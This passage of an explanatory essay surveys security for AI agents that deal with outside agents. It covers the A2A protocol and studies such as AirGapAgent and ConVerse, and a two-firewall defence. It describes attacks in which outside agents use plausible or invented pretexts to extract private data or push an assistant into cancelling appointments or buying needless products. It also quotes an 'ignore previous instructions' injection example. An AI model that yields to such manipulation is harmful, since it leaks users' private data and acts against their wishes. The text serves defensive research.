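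The leading standard for such exchanges is Agent2Agent, or A2A, which Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organisations supported it a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes how agents can cooperate without access to each other's internals. Each agent shares an "agent card" that lists its identity, capabilities and skills.

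Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol, released in March 2026, introduced signed agent cards. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the signature helps a client check that the card came from a recognised signer and hasn't been changed, but that signing is optional. Even when a card is signed, the planner is reading text written by another company, and a dishonest company can sign a card that contains an injected instruction.

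The protocol's recent development has focused on identity and compatibility. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists the other additions in version 1.0 as support for several underlying protocols, version negotiation, and multi-tenancy (one service can serve separate customers). None of these shows the recipient who else may read a message or which sources influenced it.

Two companies could add labels themselves. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data fields, shows that an agent can declare which extensions it supports. The A2UI extension already places its own data in message metadata, and labels could travel the same way. Both companies would first have to agree on names for owners and readers. The recipient should let incoming labels tighten its own labels but never relax them, as with labels that a tool attaches to its own results.

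### Requests that seem to fit the task

The assistant cannot use labels with owners to determine how much to reveal in a conversation. An outside agent arranging a dinner or a mortgage has good reason to ask for some private details, but it can also ask for others it doesn't need.

In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) studied an attack in which the outsider invents a situation that would justify disclosure. In one example, the outsider claims that aliens are invading and that it needs the user's data to save the Earth. An agent using Gemini Ultra protected 94 per cent of private data without the attack, but 45 per cent after a single such question.

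Their defence uses two models. One reads the user's task before any contact with the outsider and selects the data that seems appropriate to share. The other holds the conversation and receives only that data. If the outsider claims that the situation has changed, only the user can approve a new selection. This raised protection to 97 per cent under the same attack. But each test consisted of one question and one answer. The user's data was also already divided into fields, such as a name or an allergy, and the first model either passed on a field in full or withheld it, whereas Oskar's letter to Ruth mixes what a restaurant needs to know with what it doesn't.

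*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a harder test with longer conversations. It covers travel, real estate and insurance, with four invented users in each. The assistant can read a user's emails, calendar and financial records, and can send mail or cancel appointments. The outside agent offers real options from a catalogue while attempting one of 864 attacks. In 611 of these, it tries to obtain private information. In the other 253, it tries to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, most often by selling the user something unnecessary.

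The attacks are closely related to the task. One agent asks exactly when a user's relatives visit, supposedly to choose a suitable guest room, although it only needs to know that the user wants one. Another tries to persuade the assistant to cancel a fertility appointment by claiming this would make buying a house less stressful. Across seven models, privacy attacks succeeded 37 to 88 per cent of the time and security attacks 2 to 60 per cent. The more capable models completed more of their tasks but also leaked more.

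### Two firewalls

Abdelnabi and colleagues place a firewall on each side of the assistant. The incoming one turns the outside agent's message into a form with a fixed set of fields:

1. A model reads the message and fills in fields for that kind of task, such as a hotel's price, star rating and cancellation terms.
2. Ordinary code checks the result. It deletes any field that is not on the list, any choice outside the permitted options, and any text where a number or date belongs.
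3. The code replaces each remaining name with an identifier such as `hotel_1`, and restores the name when the assistant replies.

In one example, a travel agent offers two hotels and asks where the user works, because company rates might save 15 to 20 per cent. The model creates a field for the employer, but the code deletes it because the travel form has no such field. A question about the budget becomes only a "yes" in the field for requesting a budget. If a hotel were called "ignore previous instructions", the assistant would see only `hotel_3`.

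Ruth's planner could therefore read that one bearing is unavailable until May and another costs €3.10, and change its plan. These values still come from an untrusted source, so letting the planner place an order after reading them amounts to endorsing them. This is safer than endorsing the original message, because the form has no field for persuasive prose. However, the sales agent chooses every value, and the form can carry far more information than a yes-or-no answer.

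On the other side, a firewall model makes personal data less specific before the assistant receives it. It replaces a street address with "Paris area", an age of 45 with "adult", and a medical appointment with a date on which the user is unavailable. It removes passport numbers entirely. The model receives only the data and a fixed set of rules. It doesn't see the assistant's query or anything from the outside agent, so the outside agent cannot try to persuade it. AirGapAgent also protects its selection of data from the outside agent, but it can only share or withhold a whole item, whereas this firewall can share part of the information in an item.

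Models also write the rules, using example conversations. They take the list of fields only from harmless conversations, because an attack might otherwise introduce a field for something like a full medical history. They write the rules for personal data by comparing harmless conversations with attacks, which shows what a task needs and what an attacker would like to know.

### Results on ConVerse

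Using both firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks against GPT-5 from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent across the three areas, and that of security attacks from 60.4 to 3.4 per cent. The travel tests also measured each firewall separately.

| Protection for GPT-5, travel | Privacy attacks that succeeded (%) | Security attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5 | 55.3 |
| Coarser personal data only | 29.3 | 30.8 |
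| Incoming forms only | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| Both | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The incoming form provided nearly all the protection against security attacks, and the difference between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent is within the margin of error. It also stopped most privacy attacks, because many improper questions never reached the assistant. The assistant's travel plans remained about as good with the firewalls. During privacy attacks, they covered 95.6 per cent of what the user had asked for, compared with 96.6 per cent without firewalls, and their average quality rating rose slightly.

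Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested an adapted version of AirGapAgent on two of the four travel users. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time against it and 5.5 per cent against the two firewalls. AirGapAgent did worst on data that the task required in some form, which it passed on in full detail. Attacks on that data succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for data unrelated to the task. The comparison with the firewalls exaggerates the benefit of coarser data, because the adapted AirGapAgent had no incoming form and the firewalls had learned their rules from conversations with the same two users. When coarser data was tested alone on all four users, 29.3 per cent of privacy attacks succeeded, less than half of AirGapAgent's rate.

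The rules worked almost as well for users whose conversations they were not based on. Privacy attacks against GPT-5 succeeded in 6.4 per cent of cases for the two users whose conversations the rules were based on and in 9.1 per cent for the other two.

The attacks were not designed to defeat the firewalls, and the outside agent gave up after a few turns if the assistant resisted. The low rates therefore don't show what a determined attacker could achieve. This limitation matters less for the incoming form, because ordinary code deletes anything the form doesn't allow, however it is worded.

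### What still gets through

Most of the remaining privacy leaks were overly precise details. For example, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. In other cases, a permitted field such as an insurance claim history contained free text with exact amounts. Better rules could fix many of these leaks, but the results vary by model. Across the three areas, 16.8 per cent of privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded.

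About three-quarters of the remaining security failures were offers that met the form's requirements but didn't suit the user's needs, mostly in insurance. The code can confirm that an extra policy is a real product with a valid price, but not that the user should buy it. In the other failures, the assistant made the mistake without any influence from the outside agent. In one, it was supposed to tell a manager only that the user would be unavailable, but it also included details of the holiday.

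A false value can also pass every check. An outside agent can offer a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night, and both the rating and the price are valid entries. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the form may make such a fraud harder to spot, because it removes the pushy language that might have raised suspicion. They regard false offers as an old commercial problem, which buyers handle through booking confirmations, reputation and the law. They also suggest comparing prices with a trusted source. Ruth's firm could do that for bearings, but it could not easily check the sales agent's statement that a part is out of stock until May.

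Each kind of task needs its own form and rules. The forms in these tests had between 112 and 217 fields. They work for hotels and insurance because most of the possible answers are known. If Ruth's assistant had to negotiate the wording of a penalty clause, the important part of each message would be free text. Replacing that text with an identifier would protect the planner from it, but the planner could not then negotiate the wording.

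The design also assumes that the user's own data is trustworthy, which is not true of Ruth's mailbox. The model that makes data coarser reads whatever the mailbox contains, so a stranger's email could instruct it to pass on Oskar's letter unchanged. Ruth's firm would have to process each message separately and keep the labels on the results, so that the permitted-readers policy could still stop the letter. Even correctly coarsened facts can identify a person when combined, as those in the booking for Oskar's dinner could. The closed form limits which facts one outside agent can request, but the firewalls protect only one conversation at a time. If the assistant is dealing with a supplier, a haulier and an insurer at once, the firewalls do not limit what the three can learn by sharing their information.
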